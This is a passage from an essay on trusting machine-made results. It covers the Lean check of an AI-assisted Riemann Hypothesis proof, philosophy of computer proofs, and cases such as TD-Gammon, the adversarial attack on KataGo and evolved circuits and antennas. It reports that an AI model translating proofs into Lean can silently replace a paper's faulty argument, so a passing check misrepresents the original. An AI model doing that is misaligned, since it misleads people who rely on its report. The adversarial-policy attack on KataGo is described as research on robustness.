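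Comparator does not protect against a faulty kernel. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a proof could exploit the July bug even when people used comparator. The community therefore ran several checkers on the raw proof. Nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three minutes. Lean4lean accepted every file, although Sutherland had to raise the limit on the number of steps for five of them. Lean4lean copies part of the official kernel and also had the July bug, so its acceptance is weaker evidence than nanoda's.

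Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, each come with a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. The joint statement also lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had accepted the full export. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the export was still unfinished on 22 November, so the communities were presumably relying on someone else's run.

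The theorem could be false only if an error got past all these programs, including two that have been proved reliable. That is very unlikely, and much less likely than an undetected error in most long papers read by a few referees.

### What a formal check leaves open

Someone still has to read the statement and decide whether it means what people think. For the Riemann Hypothesis this was easy, because the definition is short and specialists had studied it for years. The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis needs more care, because mathematicians use the name for claims of different scope. As unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out, the code covers Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... It doesn't cover the wider families of L-functions that they expect to follow the same pattern. A theorem that depends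 on several new definitions would be even harder to check, and a kernel would not detect a wrong definition.

The kernel also can't show whether a result is important, since it would check a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in the same way as a proof of 5 < 6. People know the hypothesis matters because they have spent more than a century working out what would follow from it.

Official recognition is slower than any of these checks. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A formal proof gives mathematicians good reason to accept the result, but it doesn't explain why the result is true.

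### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge's statement gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure. On 23 November he said on X that it was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he finds large numbers extremely funny and had not expected anyone to take this one literally. He said he did not want a "slop writeup" attached to such a problem and could not produce anything readable himself, so he released only the Lean code. There is therefore no good reason to believe that a 250,000-page text exists. The code would fill about that many pages at 70 lines to a page, which may be why the joke seemed plausible.

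In the same post he admitted that the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He said that he should have cleaned it up but had run into unexpected difficulties, and he suspected that much of it would turn out to be unnecessary.

He was soon proved right. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude's help, published two shorter versions that prove the same results as the original. They wrote one, about 300,000 lines long, to make the reasoning easier to read. The other has about 76,000 lines, not counting comments and blank lines, or roughly one for every 230 in the original. The next day Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo said he had finished checking the compact version and the programs had found no errors. Sutherland's independent checks also gave favourable results.

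The length of the first proof was therefore a poor measure of how difficult the idea is. The shorter versions are further evidence that the theorem is true, because an argument that relied on an obscure bug would be unlikely to still pass the checker after such heavy rewriting. Sernau's team could cut freely because the kernel would reject any version missing something essential.

A person still cannot learn the argument just by reading 76,000 lines of compact code. Rubinstein is writing an explanation with help from the AI systems Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The version dated 22 November has 265 pages, but several intermediate results still lack proofs that researchers can readily follow. The kernel can't check these pages the way it checked the code.

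### Masullo's draft

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Masullo's human-written draft of a 940-page proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Vakil had planned to wait another year. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had told him of problems in the proof, "identified with the assistance of different AI models". According to thezvi, Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems.

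Specialists can read the argument in Masullo's draft but cannot yet rely on it. Alpöge's theorem is reliable because it has been checked in Lean, although specialists can barely read the proof. The Lean check also shows that Masullo's conclusion is true, at least for the functions that Alpöge's code covers. It does not show that Masullo's argument is sound, because a faulty argument can end in a true conclusion.

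AI models also report errors that aren't there, so these reports don't prove that the draft is wrong. But an expert can check a specific reported error by reading the relevant passage, without reading the other 939 pages. A real error may also be repairable. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a serious gap, which he closed about a year later with Richard Taylor's help. Until someone repairs or refutes the draft, it is weak evidence that people could have proved the hypothesis without AI.

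### The mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found a mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. They argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a successful Lean check is no evidence that the paper's argument is correct. The mismatch does not show that either the paper or the code is wrong.

The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Researchers wrote a false proof of this that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone told only that the proof "compiles in Lean" could have believed that the original argument was sound.

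The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof are subtler. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so the code proves a weaker bound than the paper states. The paper's bound may well be true. Of its m + 4 derivatives, the result uses m and a division uses one more. The remaining three are enough because the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all the points k of a flat grid is finite. However, the kernel checked the argument that uses m + 5 derivatives, not this one. The paper and the code also bound the effect of pressure with different formulas, derived by different methods.

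Bastounis and colleagues blame the way AI systems usually translate proofs into Lean. The system revises its code until Lean's kernel accepts a proof of the theorem, and no step compares that proof with the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from the paper.

They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can solve that problem in every case. Their argument concerns the hardest cases, and people can still compare a particular paper with its code. The three did so themselves, though they found it delicate and very time-consuming. GPT-6 Astra pointed out each of the two mismatches in just over three minutes when they asked it to look in the right place.

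Alpöge avoided the problem by publishing no written proof, but it will arise for Rubinstein's exposition. Even an expert reader can miss an error in such a text. Buzzard once had two AI models write an account of the theory of group schemes, and he read it without noticing that one of its claims was false. A formalisation tool then found an explicit counterexample, because it was working on the claims in the text. A tool that had to prove only a final theorem might have found a proof that didn't use the false claim, and so missed the error.

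## Is a checked result that nobody understands knowledge?

In 1976, fifty years before the Riemann proof, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Their proof relied on a computer and nobody could check it by hand, so mathematicians had to decide whether to accept it. Philosophers have argued since about what people know when they rely on such a proof.

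### What the computer did in 1976

Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879. It stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a gap in it. Appel and Haken write that they repaired Kempe's method in their own proof.

If any maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest one, with the fewest countries. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, one could shrink that country away, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use. Four colours would then be enough for the whole map, so it can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument like this shows that the smallest five-colour map can't contain it. They call a list of arrangements unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. If every arrangement on an unavoidable list is reducible,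 no map needs five colours.

Kempe's list had four entries, for a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. His argument for five neighbours was wrong, and Appel and Haken replaced that entry with nearly 1,500 larger arrangements.

To show that a list is unavoidable, they gave each country a charge of 6 minus the number of its neighbours. By Euler's formula, the charges in a map where three countries meet at every corner add up to 12. Moving charge between neighbours doesn't change the total, so some country always ends up with positive charge. Suppose every country has at least five neighbours, and each country with exactly five gives a fifth of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more. A country with five neighbours starts with one unit, so it keeps some only if it touches a country with five or six neighbours. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1 and becomes positive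 only if at least six of them give to it, and then two of those six must touch each other. Countries with eight or more neighbours can't receive enough to become positive. So every such map contains either two touching countries with five neighbours each, or a country with five neighbours touching one with six.

Those two arrangements are not reducible, so Appel and Haken needed a much more complicated way of moving the charge. They worked it out by hand, with about 500 modifications, and a reader could check it in a couple of months.

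The computer showed that the arrangements were reducible by going through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around each one. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings, not counting those that only swap one colour for another. A person looking at one a second would need 55 hours to see them all once, and the programs processed each one several times. The work took 1,200 hours on three computers, and the final proof used 1,482 reducible arrangements. The journal's referees checked the hand-made part from the notes and the rest by running an independent program.

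An earlier program, which searched for unavoidable lists, had begun to combine its authors' tricks in ways they found "much cleverer than those we would have tried". They later dropped it because its methods were hard to change. So the part of the final proof that nobody could survey was a large number of routine cases, and people understood the ideas behind it well.

### Tymoczko's objection

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem meant changing what "proof" means. He held that a proof must convince people, and that they must be able to survey it (go through it step by step) and, in principle, formalise it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof. People believed it because they knew from experience that such machines and programs are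 reliable. Tymoczko concluded that the proof had a gap "filled by the results of a well-thought-out experiment". Philosophers had traditionally held that proofs give a priori knowledge, which doesn't depend on experience, but he thought this one could not.

Tymoczko also imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, who proves many great theorems in the usual way. Simon then starts announcing results whose proofs, he says, are too long for anyone else to follow, and the other Martians accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought "by computer" fills the same kind of gap in a proof. People have better evidence about why computers are reliable than the Martians have for Simon, but that evidence is empirical.

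Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability depends on the reader, since a proof is still a proof even if a student can't follow it. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Tymoczko, because no reader could survey the 1976 computation.

In *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof*, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980) argued that ordinary proofs rest on empirical trust too. Anyone who relies on a calculation has to believe that the method is sound, that the instructions implement it correctly, that the person or machine following them made no mistake, and that the reported answer is the one obtained. For example, someone can add the numbers from 1 to 100 on paper by making 50 pairs that each sum to 101, which gives 5,050. They still rely on their own memory and care, which they know only from experience to be good enough.

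The history of the four colour theorem supports Detlefsen and Luker. Mathematicians could survey Kempe's proof, and it was wrong. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, reported a significant error in the part of Appel and Haken's proof that was done by hand, after checking about 40% of that part. Appel and Haken later corrected the error. But Detlefsen and Luker's argument doesn't defend the traditional view of proof, because if it is right, much more of mathematics is empirical than Tymoczko thought.

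Tyler Burge (1998) argues in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* that a person can know a result a priori even when it comes from someone else or from a computer. Someone following a long proof relies on memory, but "my memory works" is not one of the premises. Burge thinks eyesight plays a similar role when a person reads someone else's result. They need it to receive the result, but it isn't part of their reason for believing it. He holds that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless they have grounds for doubt. He extends this entitlement to computers because their intelligible output ultimately depends on a rational source.

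Burge's argument applies better to a proof checker than to a language model. Training may have made a language model's fluent writing more convincing, so readers have reason to doubt it and need further evidence before they accept it.

### Believing what one could not defend

People depended on reasoning they couldn't follow long before they had computers. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have supplied all the evidence for its conclusion. He argues that if an expert has good reasons for a claim, and a layperson has good reasons to think the expert does, then the layperson has good reasons to believe the claim too, even if they could neither state nor understand the expert's reasons. Insisting on thinking everything through alone would often be less rational, because the layperson's judgement is worse than the expert's.

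Hardwig saw two ways to describe the 99 authors. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it. On either description, knowledge doesn't require one mind to hold the whole argument.

Mathematicians depend on each other in the same way. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, recalls discovering as a graduate student that people cite theorems without necessarily reading the papers that prove them. He was suspicious at first, but when he asked, people could explain the proof or send him to someone who could.

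The Riemann proof differs from Hardwig's cases because it may have parts that nobody understands, whereas each part of the physicists' work was understood by at least one of the 99. Hardwig's principle is about one person getting good reasons from another, so it doesn't show what to do when the reasons exist only as a record of steps that a program has checked.

### Epistemic opacity and computational reliabilism

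Computers now do some of the work of justifying results, so people have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called this situation the anthropocentric predicament. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know all this, given their nature.

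Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two ways a person can fail to know the steps. The person may have no access to them, for instance because a computer generates and discards them too quickly. Or the person may have a full record but lack the time or mental capacity to check it. A printout of every colouring in the four colour proof would give a person access to the steps, but they still couldn't check them.

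Julian Newman objects that opacity is a symptom of bad engineering, since engineers can build software from modules that people can inspect and correct. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because a well-made module is designed to hide its inner details from its users.

They conclude that justification shouldn't require a survey of every step. They call their alternative computational reliabilism. It applies process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, to computer simulations. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

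1. Verification and validation. Engineers verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing the results with measurements.
2. Robustness analysis. Researchers change the model's assumptions and see whether the result survives.
3. The history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
4. The knowledge of experts who build and interpret simulations.

Reliability is hard to judge from a one-off result of a new kind, because it is a rate of success. A process that fails 95% of the time still succeeds one time in twenty, so one success is weak evidence that a process is reliable. Often nobody can tell whether the first case was a success, because there is no independent answer to compare it with. Several models may agree because they share a mistake, and experts have no experience with results of that kind.

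A defender can reply that an established process produced the new result. The Riemann proof was the first of its kind, but Lean's kernel had already applied the same rules to every theorem in Mathlib. This reply raises what philosophers call the generality problem. The same event can be described as "a kernel accepts a proof", which has happened an enormous number of times, or as "an AI system helps prove a famous conjecture", which has happened only a few times. How reliable the process appears depends on which description one picks.

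A sensible way to choose is to ask whether the case's novelty could make the process fail. For a kernel, the theorem's subject hardly matters, but the proof's extreme length or partly artificial authorship might expose a bug that ordinary proofs never reach. Running several separately written checkers addresses that risk. When physicists simulate matter under conditions that nobody has measured, the novelty directly threatens the simulation's reliability, because the model's equations may not hold there. Reliabilism therefore gives strong support to belief in a formally checked theorem, and much weaker support to belief in a simulation or recommendation that is the first of its kind.

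So people can know a theorem is true even when nobody understands its proof. Tymoczko's objection is about what kind of knowledge this is. Even if he is right that it is empirical, empirical knowledge can be very secure.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

Someone can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. Thurston, a Fields medallist, thought mathematicians mainly want to know why. He compared them with people new to computers who print the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't really want the list.

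Thurston thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and came from a wish to understand why four colours are enough. This is probably too generous to the critics, since Appel and Haken report that many mathematicians, particularly those educated before fast computers, thought an argument weak if people couldn't review all of it by hand. But later work suggests that Thurston was right that an explanation was missing. A shorter proof in the 1990s still needed a computer to check 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner used the proof assistant Coq to check the theorem formally, which removed most of the remaining reasons for doubt but didn't provide a simple reason why the theorem is true.

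Thurston also describes how, early in his career, he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field, although many interesting questions remained. He blamed this partly on his papers, which were hard to learn from without his background. He had also assumed that people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for their own theorems. This is Thurston's own account, and mathematicians may have stayed away largely because they feared competing with him. Still, it suggests that proving theorems can leave a field with fewer people who understand it.

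Thurston had a personal stake in this debate. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, people often forget that he was answering an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for never fully publishing the proof of one of his great theorems. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience to what others need, because others can't count on gaining a satisfactory understanding through informal channels, as he might.

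### Is an answer a solution?

In *After Math*, a post about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proofs from intelligible ones. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check without anyone needing to understand the argument. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, explain to each other, connect with what they already know and reuse. Mathematicians used to produce the two together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the main ideas. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

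De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real solution must both establish its conclusion and give understanding. They wrote that OpenAI had certainly given an answer, but it was not yet clear that it had given a solution. They quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which says it wants a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem because a proof "gives not only certitude, but also understanding". They are equally critical of intelligible arguments that fail to establish their conclusion, and cite Thurston's incompletely published proof as an example of how such arguments can hold up later work.

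Distinguishing answers from solutions is useful, but the claim that an answer is not a solution seems too strong. Alpöge's map disproved the Jacobian conjecture on the day he posted it, and Tao explained why the map works a day later. It would be odd to say that the problem was still unsolved in between. The four colour proof is hard to classify because people can understand its ideas but not its cases. De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing when they argue that mathematicians who have only an answer can't use its ideas on the next problem.

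They also expect future AI systems to produce proofs that are both formally checked and fully intelligible, so they don't base their whole defence of human mathematics on this point. They add that mathematics includes much besides solving problems, such as developing new concepts and training students.

### Can the explanation come later?

People can often use a theorem if they understand only what it states. This bears on *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, in which the economist Filipe Campante asks what use knowledge is if people can't understand it well enough to use it. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime. Mathematicians could prove that the test is always right only by assuming the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which Alpöge's code covers. Anyone who accepts the code can now drop that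 assumption without understanding any of the code. The same goes for many other results that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis.

Knowing that a theorem is true also helps people look for an explanation. They can stop searching for counterexamples and discard any theory that implies the theorem is false.

Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have released a proof he couldn't explain. According to Hindustan Times, Brian Conrad called the release "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari, who tells his students that understanding is the goal, defended it and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." Borrowing an image from Daniel Litt, he compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf, but doesn't claim to have written it.

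It is hard to predict how long that work will take. Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample took a day, while the four colour theorem still has no short explanation after fifty years. If mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first, a machine's proof can also make an explanation less likely, because fewer people will spend years looking for one. Thurston complained about this way of giving credit in 1994, and mathematicians could change it.

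The writer David Weinberger, quoted in Clark (2017), *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand*, considers the possibility that some machine knowledge will never be explained. Scientists used to reduce the world to models simple enough for a person to follow, whereas a computer can build a model as large as the data require. Weinberger calls the computer's way of justifying a conclusion alien, but he adds that alien "doesn't mean 'wrong'", and that machines may come closer to the truth than people ever could. If a subject is too complicated for a small model, a model that people could follow would be less accurate.

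People could refuse to rely on such models. Weinberger points out that societies already give up some knowledge on purpose, as when courts exclude evidence the police gathered illegally. If people do rely on them, he thinks, they must accept that some of their knowledge lies in tools they can't follow.

Weinberger is right that an opaque model isn't necessarily wrong, but opacity can hide its errors. Clark describes a bail-assessment system that had learned from biased human decisions. It favoured releasing hardened white criminals and keeping African Americans with shorter criminal records in jail. No proof checker could have caught this, because the system's output was a prediction about people, not a theorem. We can only test such a model by comparing its predictions with what happens.

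## How far does success in tests vouch for a strange solution?

In the early 1990s, a backgammon program made judgements that nobody could fully explain. Players couldn't prove that its moves were right, but they could measure how well those moves did, and they eventually changed their own openings as a result.

### Playing out a position thousands of times

TD-Gammon was a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Backgammon players roll dice to race their checkers around a track of 24 points. A lone checker is at risk, because an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. For about 30 years, nearly all experts used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to "slot", which means moving a single checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. The opponent has a good chance of hitting it there, but if they miss, the player can quickly build a strong position.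 TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a "split", which uses the 1 to separate the two back checkers.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that a few top players tried the split after Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published an article in 1992 that included TD-Gammon's analysis. They did well with it in tournaments, and others followed. By 1995 the slot had almost disappeared from tournament play.

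The analysis in Robertie's article was a rollout. An analyst sets up the position that follows each candidate move and has a computer play that position to the end several thousand times with different dice. The analyst then takes the move with the better average result to be the better move.

Rollouts are evidence because the rules decide the result of every play-out, so the program's evaluation of the starting position doesn't count towards it. Repetition averages out the luck of the dice. Suppose the result of a single game typically varies by 1.5 points around its average. After 100 play-outs of each of two moves, luck alone would typically put their averages about 0.2 points apart. After 10,000 of each, luck would account for only about 0.02 points, and a real difference of 0.1 points would be easy to see.

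In a famous position from the 1988 backgammon World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made an obvious-looking play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon would have moved two of the checkers differently, from the 21 point to the 17 point. Experts would have rejected that move because they believed the 21 point was the better place for a defensive stronghold. A rollout found TD-Gammon's move better by roughly a tenth of a point. Most experts then accepted it and began to think more highly of the 17 point in general.

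However, playing out more games doesn't correct the program's mistakes in them. The method assumes that these mistakes affect the average result about equally after either move. If one move leads to a type of position that the program handles badly, that move's average will be misleading no matter how many games are played. The assumption seems to hold fairly often. Tesauro reports that experts trusted rollouts by a merely intermediate program in most normal positions without too much contact between the sides. They trusted them less for deciding when to double the stakes, presumably because that decision depends on how good a position is in absolute terms, so errors don't cancel out as they do when comparing two similar positions.

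The tournament successes didn't depend on TD-Gammon's play, but a few tournaments contain too few games to detect a small difference between two openings. The program's matches against people were also too short to detect small differences. In its last reported session, TD-Gammon lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games. With the invented spread of 1.5 points per game, luck would typically shift the total by 9 or 10 points, so this result alone can't show that the two were equal. Robertie's opinion that the program was very close to the best players is stronger evidence, because he had also studied its moves.

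### When experts disagree with a program that beats them

Suppose a program regularly beats the experts and then plays a move that they all think is bad. Its wins show that it makes fewer or smaller mistakes than the experts on average, but not that it is probably right about this move.

In an invented example, experts and a program each choose between two moves, one of which is better, in 1,000 positions. The experts choose the worse move in 10% of positions and the program in 2%, and their mistakes are independent. The experts would be wrong and the program right in 98 positions, and the reverse would be true in 18. They disagree only in these 116 positions, so the program's move is better in 84% of their disagreements.

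| Program's error rate in this kind of position | Program right, experts wrong (per 1,000) | Experts right, program wrong (per 1,000) | Chance that the program's disputed move is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 2% | 98 | 18 | 84% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 30% | 70 | 270 | 21% |

A program can have the error rate in the last row for some positions and still win almost all its games. Suppose it errs 2% of the time in ordinary positions, which make up 95% of the total, and 30% of the time in the rest. Its overall error rate is 3.4%, about a third of the experts' rate. But when it disagrees with them in one of the rarer positions, they are right about four times out of five. These positions are only 5% of the total but produce 13% of all disagreements, because a program that errs more often disagrees with competent experts more often.

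Real experts may also do worse in unusual positions. If they too were wrong 30% of the time there, each side would be equally likely to be right when they disagreed. So to judge a disputed move, people need to know how reliable both sides are in similar positions. This is why KataGo's later analysis of move 37 is better evidence than AlphaGo's victories, although such reliability is harder to find out than who wins. Deciding which positions are similar enough is a practical form of reliabilism's problem of choosing which past cases to count.

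### How a person beat KataGo

KataGo has a weakness of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained other programs to beat it, and one of the strategies they found was simple enough for a person to carry out.

The attack works on a group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop, which the team calls a cyclic group. The attacker sets up the frame of the loop, then gradually surrounds it from outside. They must also secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. The encirclement can be quite loose. In one game, the attacker skipped a safe connecting move to close in on the loop sooner. In another, the attacker finished the encirclement at move 133 and captured the group more than 100 moves later.

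A Go expert on the team used the attack to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, while each ran 100,000 simulations per move. Even top professionals normally can't beat them at that setting. The expert also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was the strongest on the KGS Go server at the time. In one of those games, the expert gave it a nine-stone head start. Shin Jinseo, by contrast, had taken a two-stone head start when he played KataGo.

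KataGo earned its earlier record against opponents who were trying to play good Go. If a program wins 1,000 games in a row, we can be 95% confident that it loses less than about 0.3% of games of that type. But someone who knows about the cyclic attack plays a different type of game. They can steer towards the program's bad positions every time, so the rarity of those positions no longer protects it.

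Tesauro described a related danger in 1995. In a game without dice, he wrote, a program that learns from self-play may explore only a narrow part of the game and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. KataGo's general strategy is excellent, but a program that seldom meets a threat in training has little chance to learn how to answer it.

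The obvious defence is to train the program on the attack. KataGo's developer did this, and in February 2024 added positions from two newer attackers to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers could still train an attacker that exploited larger, more oblong loops. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. The original attack had won more often against an undefended KataGo, so the extra training helped but didn't remove the underlying weakness.

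### A circuit that tells time without a clock

Tests of physical designs can cover the wrong conditions as well as the wrong opponents. One example is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the chip he used, which contains a grid of small logic cells. A string of bits loaded into the chip's memory determines what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours. Thompson used one corner of the chip, with 100 cells configured by 1,800 bits.

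The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the incoming wave, but Thompson didn't provide one. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, so they had to measure periods roughly 100,000 times longer than their reaction time, which many people thought couldn't be done.

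Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the chip, played five bursts of each tone and scored the string by how much the chip's average output differed between the tones. To form the next generation, it kept the best string and made 49 new ones by recombining and slightly altering the better performers. The whole process took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

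The circuit also did well on tones outside its training. At about the temperature of the experiment, it gave a steady 5 volts for all tones above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for all tones below 1.6 kHz, as a circuit that separates high tones from low ones should.

To find out which parts mattered, Thompson held constant the outputs of as many cells as he could without harming performance. Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. One of these was vital even though its output was not connected to anything. He suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, which designers of digital circuits try to rule out.

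The circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C range that occurred during the experiment. Outside that range, its output began to flicker. It kept time only through the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

Thompson reports testing the circuit in another region of the same chip. He suspected that it would fail on other chips, since no two are exactly alike, and people often retell the story as if it had failed on all of them. In the new region, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect performance. The original success was therefore good evidence that the circuit worked on one part of one chip in one laboratory, but weaker evidence that it would work elsewhere.

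### The ST5 antenna

In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission with antennas that an evolutionary program had designed. Each antenna was a single thin wire with several bends. NASA's *Evolved Antenna* (2004) says most human designers would never think of such a shape.

The program that Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe built antennas from instructions to add a length of wire or turn in a new direction, and a simulator calculated how each one would perform. The requirements were short and numerical. At angles between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical, for example, the signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. Other requirements limited the antenna's size, its weight and how much power it reflected back to the transmitter.

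The team's first antenna had four identical arms and met these requirements. While it was going through flight tests, NASA changed the orbit, and the antenna now also had to cover the region directly overhead. A symmetrical four-armed antenna radiates nothing straight up. The test results were accurate, but they didn't cover that angle because it hadn't mattered for the original mission. The engineers changed the scoring, switched to a single arm, and had a new design and prototype within a month.

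They then tested the new antenna in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves. This was an independent check on the simulator, because errors in the simulator's equations could not improve the antenna's results there. On a model of the satellite, two evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for two of the conventional antennas a contractor had designed. The evolved antenna's designers made this comparison themselves. The main reason to trust the antenna, though, is that engineers knew what it had to do, had measured whether it did so, and could test it in conditions close to those of its use.

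This case was apparently typical. In Microwave Journal's *JEM Engineering Builds Antenna for Space*, Derek Linden said that evolved antennas had "nearly always worked as predicted by simulation" the first time anyone built them. Linden helped to invent the method and worked for the company that sold it, so he had an interest in saying this. But if he is right, a strange antenna that performs well in simulation deserves considerable trust even before anyone builds it.

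### Gravitational-wave detectors in simulation

Nobody has a comparable record of building strange gravitational-wave detectors. LIGO, the American observatory, splits a laser beam in two, sends the beams along perpendicular 4-kilometre arms and recombines them. A passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms by different amounts, which slightly changes the recombined light. People had designed every such detector by hand, using computers to help choose settings such as mirror reflectivity.

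Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, let a program called Urania choose the layout as well. Urania started from a grid full of mirrors and beam splitters. Making a mirror completely transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the program could move from one layout to another by gradually adjusting numerical settings. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found 50 layouts that beat the team's baseline in simulation.

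For a fair baseline, the team took Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, and optimised more than 50 of its settings for the same frequencies, so any remaining advantage had to come from the new layout. The largest advantage was for signals from neutron stars that have just merged, where the best design was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. Such a detector would reach 4.1 times as far and survey about 69 times the volume of space, so it might detect proportionately more events. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page from Adhikari's group, puts the gain in volume at about 50-fold.

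Marginal Revolution's *AI and the Detection of Gravity Waves* (2025) quotes Rana Adhikari telling Wired that at first the designs looked like "alien things" and had no sense of symmetry or beauty. The team later simplified several designs and explained them using known physics, which is some reassurance that they don't depend on a bug. But the simpler version of the neutron-star design is half as sensitive as the original. Because the volume of space a detector can observe grows with the cube of its sensitivity, that would reduce a 69-fold gain in volume to about 9-fold.

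The simplified designs also had a serious fault that the original score hadn't measured. The random motion of atoms in the mirrors' coatings produces noise, which was unacceptably high in designs with very short cavities between the mirrors. The team raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity, the model still leaves out several other problems, including ground vibration and the difficulty of keeping the mirrors aligned, and adding them may change which layouts are best. Some beam splitters would have to match their specification to within about 0.1%.

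Quanta Magazine's headline *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* goes too far if it includes these gravitational wave detectors, which have worked only in simulation. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* is more careful, and reports that a few of the designs could become upgrades to existing observatories after successful tests. The simulations are a good reason to run those tests, but not yet to rebuild an observatory.

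### Exploits and discoveries

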